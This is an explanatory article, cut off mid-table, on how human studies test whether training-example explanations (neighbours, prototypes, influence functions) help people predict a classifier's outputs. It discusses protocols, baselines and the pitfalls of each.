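# Do a model's training examples help people predict its output? How human studies test example-based explanations

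## What does it mean for training examples to help someone anticipate a model?

An example-based explanation explains a machine-learning model's output by showing a person a few examples, usually from the model's training data. The person has to work out how the examples relate to the output. Other common kinds of explanation highlight words in the input or list the features that mattered most. Researchers have proposed many ways to choose examples, but they often test these methods by calculation alone, which doesn't show whether the examples help people. One way to find out is to ask people to predict the model's output with and without the examples, and compare how often they are right.

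*The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers* (2024) formalizes the idea. For an input t and the model's output f(t), an explainer returns a set E(t) of training examples, each with its features, its label and a score for its importance to f(t).

A film-review classifier will serve as the running case. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, built one by training BERT, a language model, further on 10,000 labelled examples. It sorted 89.6% of 872 held-out examples correctly into positive and negative. Suppose a classifier of this kind receives an invented review: "The plot is full of holes, the effects are cheap, and I grinned from start to finish." The writer enjoyed the film, so the true label is positive. The classifier's output is negative. The explanation consists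 of five training reviews, also invented:

| Training review | Label |
|---|---|
| "A plot full of holes and a script full of clichés." | negative |
| "Cheap effects, cheaper jokes." | negative |
| "Dull from start to finish." | negative |
| "The story has holes you could drive a bus through." | negative |
| "Cheap, silly and a pleasure from start to finish." | positive |

A person who reads these five examples can guess that the classifier labels a review "negative" when it complains about plot and effects, whatever else the review contains. The examples have helped if the guess is right and the person can use it to predict the classifier's output on other reviews.

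### Neighbours and prototypes

The simplest way to pick the five is to choose the training reviews closest to the input. Before a neural network labels a review, it turns the review into a list of numbers called an internal representation. The nearest neighbour is the training example whose representation is closest to the input's. In *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues (2021) took the representation from the network's second-to-last layer and measured closeness by Euclidean distance, dot product and cosine, which depends only on the angle between two lists of numbers.

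Whether similar training examples reveal the cause of an error depends on the representation used to find them. Pezeshkpour's group also studied a classifier that decides whether one sentence follows from another, focusing on cases where it wrongly answered "follows" because the two sentences shared many words. The top neighbours in the classifier's own representation had an average word overlap of 0.56, against 0.40 for training examples drawn at random. When the researchers searched with a general-purpose sentence encoder instead, the figure was 0.39, no better than random, so those neighbours did not reveal the cause of the error.

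However, a training example's closeness to the input doesn't show whether it counts for or against the model's output. The fifth review in the table is close to the input in wording, but its label is the opposite of the output. A supporting example is a training example that a selection method ranks as favouring the output being explained, and an opposing example is one that the method ranks as counting against it. A neighbour search ranks examples only by distance, so its closest cases have to be used in place of supporting examples. Pezeshkpour and colleagues warn that similarity is not guaranteed to reflect influence at all.

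A prototype is a representative case, chosen or learned, to which the model or the explanation compares new inputs. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, built a film-review classifier around prototypes, 40 for each label. For a new review with representation z, the classifier computes the similarity exp(−‖z − p‖²) to every prototype p. Each label receives the score of its most similar prototype, and the classifier outputs the label with the higher score. The example a person sees is therefore part of the calculation rather than a reconstruction made afterward. This approach requires building such a classifier first, and people then learn about that classifier rather than some other model.

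### Influence functions

Influence functions begin with a counterfactual: how would this output change if one training example had more weight, or none? Retraining the classifier once for each of 10,000 reviews would answer the question at an absurd cost. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a technique from robust statistics that estimates the answer from the trained model alone. For a training example z and an input t, the score is

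influence(z, t) = ∇L(t)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

L is the loss, a number that is high when the model gives a low probability to the label in question. The last factor, ∇L(z), is the training gradient, which measures how the loss on the training review z would change with each of the model's parameters. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It measures how sharply that loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values in each direction. Its inverse, H⁻¹, therefore enlarges the training gradient in directions where the loss rises slowly and shrinks it where the loss rises quickly. Multiplying H⁻¹ by the training gradient gives, apart from the sign, how the parameters would shift if z had slightly more weight in training. The first factor, ∇L(t), is the test gradient, which measures how the loss on the review being explained, t, changes with each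 parameter. It converts the shift in parameters into a change in that loss.

With the sign convention used here, a positive score marks a supporting example and a negative score marks an opposing one. Removing a supporting example from a training set of n examples would raise the loss on t by roughly its score divided by n. Koh and Liang put a minus sign in front of the formula, so supporting examples have negative scores in their paper, which is easy to miss when comparing studies.

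Computing the loss also requires a label, which for a misclassified review could be either the true label or the one the model predicted. Han and colleagues used the predicted label because they wanted to know why the model made that prediction. In the running case, that label is "negative", so the supporting examples are those that made "negative" more likely. Using the true label would reverse the ranking, because with two labels, whatever makes one more likely makes the other less likely. A study that made this mistake would present opposing examples as supporting ones for every review the classifier misjudged.

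The derivation of the scores assumes a strictly convex loss and a fully trained model. Neither condition holds for BERT, so researchers add a damping term to the Hessian. To check the resulting scores, Han's team removed the most supportive tenth of the training set and retrained the model. Its confidence in its original predictions fell by 6.0% on average, compared with 1.7% when a random tenth was removed. This supports the ranking, but a tenth of this training set is 1,000 reviews. On a similar film-review task, Pezeshkpour and colleagues removed only the 50 most influential examples, and the predicted probability fell by 0.054, compared with 0.028 for 50 random ones. Five examples on a screen can account for very little of an output, so calling them "supporting" describes only their place in a ranking.

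### Why outliers come out on top

In Koh and Liang's formula for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, one factor in the training gradient drives the highest scores. This factor is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label for that training example. It is 0.01 for a review that the model fits well, with a probability of 0.99 on its training label, and 0.90 for a mislabelled or very odd review with a probability of 0.10 on its training label. Other things equal, the odd review has ninety times as much influence on the model's output, whatever the input.

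Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, measured the consequence on a logistic regression that recognises handwritten digits. They found the top-scoring training example for each of 10,000 test images. Only 2,704 different examples appeared, and the model gave their own labels an average probability of 0.168. The same poorly fitted examples therefore "explained" thousands of unrelated images. Such examples can help an engineer find bad data, but they are much less useful to someone trying to predict what the classifier will do with the next input.

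Their correction, relative influence or RelatIF, divides the score by the size of the parameter shift that the training example causes:

relative influence(z, t) = influence(z, t) / ‖H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)‖

An outlier has a large numerator because it moves the whole model, and the denominator cancels that advantage. The ranking then depends on how closely the direction of the shift matches the direction that matters for this particular input, which amounts to ranking by cosine. A second version divides by the square root of the example's influence on itself and gives similar results. On the digits, the number of different top examples rose to 8,582 and their average probability to 0.929. For each of 100 test images, Barshan and colleagues also retrained the model without the top example. Removing the RelatIF choice moved the parameters about a tenth as far as removing the plain influence choice (0.004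 against 0.039), yet the loss on the test image rose by 0.0084 against 0.0106. The standard errors were about 0.0025, so the two increases in loss are hard to tell apart.

One example is a classifier that labels surnames by language. For the input "Vasyukov", which it labeled Russian, plain influence returned names such as Tokovoi, Nasikan and Bakai, all Russian names that the classifier mislabels as Japanese. RelatIF returned Gasyukov, Tsayukov and Tzarakov. A reader who sees the shared ending in the RelatIF list can expect the classifier to label another "-kov" name Russian, but the plain influence list doesn't suggest this pattern.

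Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) reached a related conclusion in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*. They put several relevance measures through three tests of minimal requirements, and the cosine between loss gradients, which drops the Hessian but keeps the normalisation, did best. None of this work involved asking people to predict anything. Barshan and colleagues call their examples more intuitive but leave a large user study to others.

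### Scoring people against the model

Simulatability is how accurately a person can predict a model's outputs. A rater is a participant in a study that measures simulatability, and an item is an input on which raters answer. In forward simulation, the rater predicts the model's output for a given input. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed this task in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* and specified that the rater must match the model "regardless of the true output". In counterfactual simulation, the rater sees an input and the model's output, then predicts the output for an edited input. For example, the rater sees that the model labeled the running review negative, then predicts the label after "the effects are cheap" is changed to "the effects are dazzling". Doshi-Velez and Kim originally imagined asking raters which edit would change the output. Hase and Bansal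 instead asked raters to predict the output for a given edit, because this is easier to do on a large scale, and "counterfactual simulation" has that meaning here.

A condition is one version of the study, defined by what raters are shown. One condition might show the five supporting reviews, another no examples, and a third, the random-example baseline, five training reviews drawn at random. In this report, training examples help if simulatability is higher with them than without them. Chance level is the accuracy expected from guessing, which depends on the answer options and how they are scored. For example, guessing at random between two labels is right half the time. Label copying means predicting the output by repeating the most common label among the examples shown. In the running case, four of the five labels are negative, so a rater who counts labels without reading the reviews gets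 the item right.

Suppose two raters see the running review, and one answers "negative" and the other "positive". The study tests how well people predict the classifier, which output "negative", so only the first rater is scored as correct. The review is in fact positive, and the second rater may well be the better reader of film reviews.

A rater who judged every review correctly, without considering the model, would match Han's classifier on 89.6% of its 872 test examples. Knowing about the classifier could improve the rater's predictions only on the remaining 91 or so. This is why Hase and Bansal balanced their items by whether the model was right. If the model misclassifies half of the items, the same rater would match it on only 50% of them.

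Predicting an output is also different from accepting it. Overreliance means accepting a model's output when it is wrong. Suppose the model wrongly outputs "negative", and raters who see this output must decide for themselves whether the reviewer liked the film. A rater persuaded by the five examples to answer "negative" has overrelied on the model, although the same answer would be correct in forward simulation because it matches the model's output.

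Raters also differ in skill and attention, and some reviews are harder than others. Rating noise is the variation in answers that comes from these differences and not from the explanation. One person's answers tend to resemble each other, so 20 answers from each of 50 raters usually provide less information than one answer from each of 1,000 raters. The design effect is the factor by which collecting repeated answers from the same rater increases the variance of an estimate.

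### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations of explanations by how much of the real situation they include. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formal measure as a proxy for the quality of an explanation, without involving people. Most of the evidence above on selection methods is of this kind, since it comes from measuring word overlap, counting different top examples, or retraining the model after removing examples. In human-grounded evaluation people do a simplified task, while in application-grounded evaluation they do the real one, such as doctors making diagnoses. For application-grounded evaluation, Doshi-Velez and Kim want explanations written by humans as a baseline.

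Prediction studies belong to the human-grounded level because guessing what a review classifier will output is not a task people do in their jobs. The task is cheap to run, lay people can do it, and every answer is plainly right or wrong. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a survey of experiments on people who make decisions with AI assistance, found that forward simulation was the most common objective test of whether people understand a model. Objective tests are useful because, as the survey also points out, people can feel that they understand a model when they do not. Tests on real tasks are much rarer. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for language models, attributes this to the time they take and to how closely each is tied to a single application.

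Doshi-Velez and Kim ask that a simplified task keep the essence of the real one. Whether output prediction does this depends on the application. An auditor who wants to know how a classifier will treat a new kind of review needs roughly the skill that forward simulation measures. A moderator deciding whether to overrule the classifier has to recognise when it is wrong, which predicting its output does not require. For example, a rater can predict "negative" for the running review without noticing that the reviewer enjoyed the experience.

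## What should raters be asked to do?

A rater can do well on a prediction test without learning anything from the explanation if the explanation contains the answer or a simple guess is right most of the time. Hase and Bansal designed their protocol to rule out both cases. It is a good starting point for testing training examples as explanations, although it leaves some problems open.

### The protocol, phase by phase

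Their forward test had four phases:

1. The rater read 16 examples, each with its true label and the model's output but no explanation.
2. The rater predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs, depending on the time available, and could not look back at the learning examples.
3. The rater returned to the same 16 examples, now with explanations.
4. The rater predicted the outputs for the inputs from phase 2 again.

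The accuracy in phase 4 minus the accuracy in phase 2 is the estimate of how much the explanations helped.

The counterfactual test needed only two rounds. In both, the rater saw up to 32 inputs with their true labels and the model's outputs, then predicted the model's output for an edited version of each input. The second round added an explanation of the output for the original input. An algorithm edited the film reviews by swapping up to five words for related ones, which sometimes produced odd sentences such as "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events." Hase and Bansal kept these sentences because a model still produces an output for them, and they wanted to cover all of its possible behavior.

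Keeping the explained examples separate from the test inputs stops raters from reading the answer off the explanation. LIME, one of the methods in the study, fits a linear model around a single input and lists the most important words with their weights, along with the model's predicted probability. A rater who saw this explanation for a test input would already know the model's prediction. Hase and Bansal point to three earlier studies that tested people on inputs whose explanations they had seen.

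The baseline of unexplained examples helps separate the effect of the explanations from what raters can learn from the examples alone. After seeing sixteen inputs with the model's outputs but no explanations, raters correctly predicted 69.71% of outputs in the forward test and 63.13% in the counterfactual test, compared with 50% for guessing. A study that compared explained examples with no examples at all could have credited the explanations with part of that improvement over guessing.

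Balancing the items so that the model is right on half of them removes the advantage of simply giving the true label. Hase and Bansal also made half of the outputs in the forward test positive and half negative, so always answering "negative" scores 50%. In the counterfactual test, the edit had an even chance of changing the output, so repeating the original output also scores about 50%. A screening test checked that raters understood this. However, a balanced score does not estimate how well someone would predict the model in ordinary use, because the review classifier was right on 80.93% of its test reviews, not half. Researchers can correct for this by reporting accuracy separately for items the model got right and items it got wrong. For example, a rater who predicts 90% of the model's correct outputs and 50% of its errors scores 70% on a balanced test, but would predict about 82% of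 outputs in ordinary use.

Finally, raters had to answer every item. This matters for methods such as Anchor, which returns a rule that holds only under certain conditions. A rule that begins "if the review contains the word 'bittersweet'" doesn't help with a review that lacks the word. If raters could skip items, someone who answered only 4 of 32 and got them all right would score 100%. If they had to guess on the other 28, they would score about 56% (18 of 32).

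### What Hase and Bansal found

The raters were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics and who took the tests in person. The researchers excluded two who failed the screening test and one who finished implausibly fast. Ten raters took a second test with different data and a different method. This gave 39 user tests with 2,166 responses.

Five of the ten conditions used film reviews, and five used tabular data, where the model used a person's record to predict whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. Besides LIME, Anchor and prototypes, the study tested a "decision boundary" method, which shows a series of edits, the last of which flips the output, and a composite of all four. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. The first two columns pool both kinds of data, and the last two pool both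 kinds of test.

| Explanation | Forward | Counterfactual | Film reviews | Tabular data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +5.70 ± 9.05 | +5.25 ± 10.59 | +0.99 ± 9.58 | +11.25 ± 8.83 |
| Anchor | +0.86 ± 10.48 | +5.66 ± 7.91 | +1.71 ± 9.43 | +5.01 ± 8.58 |
| Prototype | −2.64 ± 9.59 | +9.53 ± 8.55 | +3.68 ± 9.67 | +1.68 ± 10.07 |
| Decision boundary | −0.92 ± 11.87 | +2.48 ± 11.62 | −1.93 ± 13.25 | +5.27 ± 10.08 |
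| Composite | −2.07 ± 8.51 | +7.36 ± 9.38 | +3.80 ± 11.09 | +0.33 ± 10.30 |

Only two of the twenty intervals exclude zero, those for LIME on tabular data (p = .014) and for prototypes in the counterfactual test (p = .032). With twenty comparisons, chance alone would produce about one. Only the prototype result bears on training examples, and it is imprecise, with an interval from about 1 to 18 points. Prototypes made no detectable difference in the forward test (p = .566). Hase and Bansal suggest that prototypes may help only when people see them next to the input. Some raters also said they struggled during the prediction phases to remember what they had learned earlier.

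Even the counterfactual gain may not be due to the examples. Each prototype explanation also included the score of the predicted label and up to six features, with weights for how much each contributed to the similarity between the input and the prototype. The score probably helped little, because the balancing gave every edit an even chance of changing the output, whatever the original score was. The feature weights are a more plausible cause. One review read "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", and the model classified it as positive. The prototype explanation showed a lukewarm review of another film and named "but" and "funny" as the important words. The edit kept both words, and the output stayed positive. With prototype or LIME explanations, five of six answers were right, up from three of six. For the "teary film" sentence, where the output changed to negative, the prototype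 explanation named no important words, and no method improved accuracy. Two items are too few to be sure that the weights helped, but a study of example-based explanations should show the examples without the weights, or add a condition with the weights alone.

### Testing the same people twice

In the second round of Hase and Bansal's study, raters answered the same items again, and in the forward test they had also read the learning examples twice. No group repeated the test without explanations, so the design can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of practice. Hase and Bansal therefore go too far when they attribute any improvement in the second round to the explanations.

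The table hints at how much this could matter. In the counterfactual test all five methods improved accuracy, by an unweighted average of 6.1 points. In the forward test the average was 0.2. Perhaps all five methods help a little when the explanation is next to the input. Perhaps a second look at the same pair of sentences is worth about six points whatever comes with it, in which case the prototypes added only three or four. A group that went through both rounds without explanations would have told the two apart. The effect of the examples would then be

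(second − first round, with examples) − (second − first round, without examples).

In a within-rater design, the same person answers under more than one condition. Each rater serves as their own comparison, so differences in skill largely cancel. If someone correctly predicts 80% of outputs without examples and 84% with them, that is evidence of a four-point gain, however good other raters are. The main weakness is that raters can carry what they learn from the examples into later conditions. Swapping the order for half of the raters, the usual remedy for practice effects, works poorly here because raters who see the examples first can't unlearn what they learned before the condition without examples.

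A between-rater design avoids the problem by giving each person only one condition. *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) used this design to study a model that answers questions about images. Each of the 280 online workers did only one task, so that nobody brought familiarity with the model from an earlier task. This made recruitment slow. The tasks were also long for crowdsourcing, averaging 10 and 24 minutes for the two types, so only people willing to do long tasks took part. A between-rater design also leaves differences in skill between the groups in the comparison, so it needs more raters to average them out.

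Seeing several kinds of explanation can change people's answers, at least when they are giving opinions. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), a study of how fair people find automated decisions, used a between-rater experiment, then a within-rater one in which participants saw several styles of explanation for a single case. Explanations that cited a similar earlier case got lower ratings for appropriateness and fair process than some other styles, but mainly in the within-rater experiment, where participants could compare styles.

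For training examples, a mixed design makes the most sense. Every rater takes a test without examples, then takes it again with supporting examples, random examples or no examples, assigned at random. The first test accounts for much of the difference in skill between raters, and the group without examples shows how much practice alone changes scores. Each rater sees at most one kind of example, so seeing one kind can't affect how they read the other.

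Researchers must also decide whether all raters should see the same items. Hase and Bansal gave everyone the same inputs within each kind of data, so that differences in difficulty could not favour one method. They acknowledge that each additional test then adds less information, which widens the confidence intervals. One compromise is to divide raters into cohorts, give each cohort different test items, and use the same cohorts in every condition.

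### Should raters find out whether they were right?

Chandrasekaran and colleagues gave feedback to only some raters, and it mattered far more than the explanations did. Each rater saw one question, such as "What room is this?", with 100 images. The first 50 were for training and the last 50 for testing. Raters in the feedback groups learned the model's answer after each training guess, but nobody received feedback during the test.

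The model had 1,000 possible answers, and raters predicted the exact one for 21.27% of the test images without feedback and 51.11% with it. Some of this gain could come from learning the model's most common answers, since always giving the most common answer to each question would score 31.43%. The other 20 points require raters to learn something else, such as which kinds of image go with which answers. In an easier task, raters predicted only whether the model would answer correctly. Feedback raised their accuracy by about 13 points from 62.66%, while always predicting that the model would be correct would have scored 58.29%.

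The explanations were heat maps of the image regions and question words that influenced the model's answer, and bars showing its confidence in its top five answers, with the answers left out. They made no significant difference to either task, whether or not raters had received feedback. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found it easy to "hallucinate patterns" in the explanations when they tried the tasks themselves.

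Fifty inputs with the model's answers are also examples, but they show what the model does with other inputs, whereas training examples show what it was taught. A study that gave feedback only to the raters with training examples could not separate the effects of the two. If everyone gets feedback, the study measures whether training examples further help someone who has already seen the model's answers, as an auditor would have. Hase and Bansal's first learning phase gave all their raters this experience. Without feedback, the study measures whether training examples help a newcomer. Feedback during the test is best avoided, because raters would keep learning while the researchers were trying to measure what they already knew.

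### When the labels give away the answer

Training examples can also leak the model's output, because each comes with a label. In Hase and Bansal's prototype classifier, the output is by definition the label of the most similar prototype, so a rater who saw that prototype and its label could copy the label and be right every time. Influence functions score training examples by how much they favour the predicted label, so the top examples will often have that label. A neighbour search does not use the output, but it usually relies on the representation from which the network calculates the output, so the neighbours' labels often match the output too.

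Suppose the most common label among five supporting examples matches the output for 90% of inputs. Raters who copy that label will be right 90% of the time. If the training set is evenly split, raters who copy the most common label among five random examples will be right about half the time. The supporting examples then score about 40 points higher than the random ones, even if no rater reads the reviews. A random-example baseline doesn't correct for this copying, because the labels of random examples don't reveal the output.

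These raters answered "negative" because the examples favoured "negative". But people normally see an explanation together with the output it explains. If all they can do with the examples is work out an output they can already see, they learn nothing new about the model from the examples.

One remedy is to hide the labels. In a film-review task this achieves little, because anyone can tell that "Dull from start to finish" is negative. It conceals only the unexpected labels, such as that of a glowing review filed as negative by mistake, and those may be what a person needs to see to understand a strange output. In a task where people can't judge the labels themselves, hiding them stops the copying, but then raters don't know which output the examples support.

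Another remedy is to show the examples for one input and ask about a different one. In the forward version, raters study several explained inputs and then predict the outputs for new ones, which requires a good memory and some ability to generalise. In the counterfactual version, the examples stay in view, so the rater would see the five training reviews while predicting the output for the edited review. Copying the examples' label would then give the same answer as repeating the original output, which is right only half the time in a balanced set, where half the edits change the output. The examples must still be those selected for the original review, because selecting new ones for the edited review would bring back the leak.

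The drawback of this remedy is that the result depends on how the researchers edit the inputs. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict how a language model would answer altered versions of yes/no questions, first without and then with the model's own written explanation of its original answer. Without explanations, accuracy ranged from 36% when the edit reversed an assumption in the question to 82% when it replaced a word like "all" with "some". The explanations raised overall accuracy by two percentage points. On the easier edits, many raters assumed that the model would give the same answer, so the explanation could add little.

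The third remedy keeps the raters' task the same and scores label copying as if it were another rater. Researchers calculate how often the most common label matches the output, then look at the items where it doesn't. If the label matches on 90% of 200 items, a rater who copies it will be wrong on the other 20. Researchers can look for more such items until they make up half of the test, much as Hase and Bansal did with the model's errors. But these items are unusual by construction, so the result may not hold for ordinary ones. There are also no such items for a prototype classifier that displays its most similar prototype.

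The second and third remedies work well together. A counterfactual test with visible labels lets raters use everything the examples contain, and the score for label copying shows how much of their accuracy they could have achieved without reading the examples' text.

### Letting raters experiment with the model

A rater who has only read a few examples may have a hunch about the model but no way to check it. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) let 173 participants test their hunches by editing hotel reviews that classifiers had labelled as genuine or fake. For each review, participants first guessed the classifier's output. They then had three minutes to edit the text to lower the classifier's confidence in its original label, without changing the writer's opinion of the hotel. The classifier's output and confidence updated as they typed.

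Groups that received explanations saw the important words highlighted, but only during training. One test review followed every two training reviews, so participants did not have to remember much for long. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), a study of image classifiers, participants similarly learned in three sessions of five images and took a test on seven new images after each session. Arora's participants completed 20 training and 10 test reviews in about 90 minutes. They averaged 7.5 edits per review, so each saw the classifier's output for around 225 different texts.

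Participants still could not predict the classifiers' outputs well. For a classifier based on BERT, the group without explanations guessed 57.1% of outputs correctly. The groups with explanations scored between 55.7% and 60.5%, none significantly different from the group without. For a simple linear classifier, the figures were 53.1% without explanations and 54.5% with them. Participants may have done little more than give their own opinion of each review. People can tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones only about 60% of the time, and the BERT classifier was right 89.8% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's, their opinions would match its output on about 58% of reviews (0.60 × 0.898 + 0.40 × 0.102).

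The editing results were different. One group saw highlights and lists of 20 words for each label, taken from a linear model that the researchers had trained to imitate BERT. In the test phase, this group's edits flipped the output for 31.6% of reviews, compared with 12.4% for the group without explanations. Yet its prediction accuracy was the lowest of the BERT groups. Arora and colleagues argue that people can learn which words push the output one way or the other without knowing how all the words in a review combine, and that editing measures this partial knowledge. They also report that explanations of the linear classifier helped people reduce its confidence by about 3 points in the test phase. That result is less certain because the paper's text gives p < .05, but its table gives p < .1 and an interval from −0.2 to 6.0.

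An editing task is therefore worth adding to a prediction test, but it can't replace one, because a person can fool a classifier by finding a few words that change its output, whereas predicting the output means weighing everything in the review. Arora's explanations also consisted of words, not training examples. *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (Suresh, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) describes an interface that would suit a similar experiment with examples. In its case study of heart recordings, a user sees a recording's nearest neighbours and can alter the recording to see how the output changes.

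### Why not just ask whether the examples help?

Asking people what they think of an explanation is quicker than testing them. Hase and Bansal did both. Raters scored each explanation from 1 to 7 on whether it showed them why the system "thought what it did". If higher scores meant more useful explanations, raters would have predicted the system's output more accurately after seeing explanations they rated highly. When a rating rose from 4 to 5, the associated change in accuracy was between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points for film reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 for tabular data. As Hase and Bansal acknowledge, these intervals allow for a modest relationship, but they don't establish one.

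Each method's average rating was no better a guide. Raters gave the composite explanations some of the highest scores, but those explanations produced no clear improvement. On tabular data, prototypes had the lowest average rating of the five methods (4.20), but they were the only method with a clear gain in the counterfactual test. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) refers to an "established positive correlation" between simulatability and people's judgements of how useful an explanation is, but Hase and Bansal's data give that claim little support.

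Confidence can mislead in the same way. In Hong and Roth's study, average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale when people could read the model's explanations, while accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. With 28 raters, that two-point gain could easily be noise, and Hong and Roth give no confidence interval for it, though they describe the explanations as helping people. Some raters first guessed correctly, then changed their answer because of a plausible detail in the explanation that had no bearing on the model's next answer.

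The gap also appears when people make decisions with a model's help. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021), participants could change an input and see how the prediction changed. When judging whether defendants would reoffend, people with these interactive explanations were more likely to find the assistance useful, but they did not make better decisions.

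The largest of these opinion studies used actual training examples. In *The effects of example-based explanations in a machine learning interface*, Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019) showed example-based explanations to 1,150 users of QuickDraw, a website where people draw an object and a neural network tries to recognise it. "Normative" explanations were training drawings of the object the user had been trying to draw, and "comparative" explanations were similar-looking drawings of other things. When the network failed to recognise a drawing, users who saw normative examples felt they understood the system better and thought it more capable. Comparative examples did not always improve opinions, possibly because they sometimes exposed the network's limitations.

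A prediction test could even reverse the ranking of the two kinds of example. A user who learns from a comparative example that the network confuses two objects may have a lower opinion of the network but predict its next mistake more accurately.

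## What should the supporting examples be compared with?

Suppose raters correctly predict 70% of a review classifier's outputs after seeing supporting examples. They might have scored 50% by guessing, 68% with no examples, or 72% with five randomly chosen reviews. Readers need those other scores to tell whether the supporting examples helped, because each comparison can rule out a different explanation for the 70%.

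The table lists seven comparisons in order of strictness. Researchers can calculate the scores for guessing, true labels and label copying from the items alone, but they need raters for the other four.

| Comparison | What a higher score with supporting examples shows |
|---|---|
| Guessing | Raters can predict something about the outputs, for whatever reason |
| Always giving the true label | Raters match the model on some of its errors |
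| No examples | Showing these examples helps |
| Random examples | The choice of examples matters |
| Random examples of the predicted class | The examples' resemblance to the input matters, not just their labels |
| Examples found by plain word overlap | Looking inside the model improves the choice |
| Label copying | Raters get something from the examples beyond their labels |

The comparisons are ordered by how much beating each one would show, not by how high each will score. Raters sometimes do worse with random examples than with none, so a method can beat random examples and still leave people worse off than no examples would.

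### Guessing and true labels

If a rater picks label k with probability g(k), whatever the input, and the model outputs k on a share f(k) of the items, the rater's expected accuracy is

chance level = Σ g(k) · f(k), summed over all labels.

A rater who chooses between two labels by flipping a coin scores 50% on average, however often the model outputs each label. A rater who always gives the model's most common output may score much higher, because the score equals that output's share of the items. In Chandrasekaran's image study, guessing at random would have scored 0.1% and always giving each question's most common answer would have scored 31.43%, so raters' scores should be compared with the higher figure.

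Always giving the true label scores 50% on balanced items. Balancing also removes the advantage of raters who are good but imperfect judges, as long as their mistakes are unrelated to the model's. If a rater judges a share a of the items correctly and the model is right on a share m, then with two labels the rater's own opinions match the model's output on

a · m + (1 − a)(1 − m)

of the items. When m is one half, this equals one half for any value of a.

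However, people and models often make mistakes on the same items. A sarcastic review may fool both. Suppose a classifier gets half the reviews right, and a rater correctly judges 90% of those but only 30% of the rest. The rater's opinions then match the output on 90% of the first half and 70% of the second, or 80% overall, although the rater knows nothing about the classifier. Balancing the items can't prevent this. A group that sees no examples shows how well people can predict the output from their own opinions alone.

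### Why "no examples" is not enough

Comparing examples with no examples shows whether they are worth including, but not why they helped. People who see examples also spend longer on the task, read more text of the relevant kind and may feel that they ought to be able to answer.

Medical trials deal with a similar problem by giving one group a placebo. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) did the same in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, which tested heat maps rather than training examples. They asked 1,058 online workers to guess people's ages from photographs. Working alone, people were off by 10.0 years on average. The error fell to 8.4 years when they saw a model's guess, and to 8.0 when they also saw a heat map of the pixels that influenced that guess. When the heat map was instead a meaningless one, placed at random on the background, the error was 8.7 years.

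The model's guess reduced the error, and adding heat maps of any kind made no significant difference. Comparing only the first and last of these groups would wrongly attribute a 1.3-year reduction in error to meaningless heat maps. Participants still gave the random maps an average of 4.71 out of 7 when asked whether the explanations were easy to understand and seemed reasonable, compared with 5.37 for the real ones.

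Random training examples are a similar control, since they take up the same space on the screen and need about as much reading. They aren't a pure placebo, because a newcomer can still learn something about the task from five random film reviews with their labels. But they hold constant everything except how the examples were chosen. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* doesn't include this comparison. It calculates simulatability by training one stand-in model with explanations and another without, then subtracting the second model's accuracy from the first's. A positive score could mean that the explanations were relevant, or that any extra text would have helped.

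### ProtoTEx

*PROTOTEX* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) compared supporting examples with random ones by testing whether people could predict a text classifier's output. The classifier decides whether a sentence from a news article contains propaganda, based on the sentence's distance from each of 20 learned prototypes. Each prototype is a list of numbers that people can't interpret, so the explanation shows the training sentence closest to it. For each input, people saw five training sentences, one for each of the five prototypes that most influenced the output.

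The participants were workers in the United States on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Das and colleagues selected 20 test sentences, five from each of four groups:

- sentences with propaganda that the classifier recognised
- sentences with propaganda that it missed
- sentences without propaganda that it passed
- sentences without propaganda that it wrongly flagged

The classifier was right on half of the sentences, and half of its outputs were "propaganda". Hase and Bansal's forward test balanced its items in the same two ways. Participants knew that the classifier would be wrong half of the time. They also received definitions and examples of the four kinds of propaganda in the test, such as loaded language and exaggeration. The study collected 540 responses across two tasks.

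In the prediction task, raters saw a sentence with either five prototype examples or five random training sentences. They then said whether the classifier would find propaganda in it, choosing "definitely", "probably", "probably not", "definitely not" or "I have no idea". Raters predicted the output correctly in 50% of cases with the prototype examples and 43.3% with the random ones. Das and colleagues conclude that prototype examples help people predict the model's output better than random examples.

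Raters answered "I have no idea" in 8% of responses with prototype examples and 23.3% with random examples, which affects how the two conditions compare. Das and colleagues put the chance level at 40%, because a rater who picks blindly among the five options would choose one on the correct side two times in five. This implies that they counted "I have no idea" as an error. The table shows their figures recalculated on that assumption.

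| | Prototype examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 43.3% |
| Wrong | 42% | 33.4% |
| No answer | 8% | 23.3% |
| Correct among those who answered | 54% | 56% |
| Correct if non-answers became coin flips | 54% | 55% |

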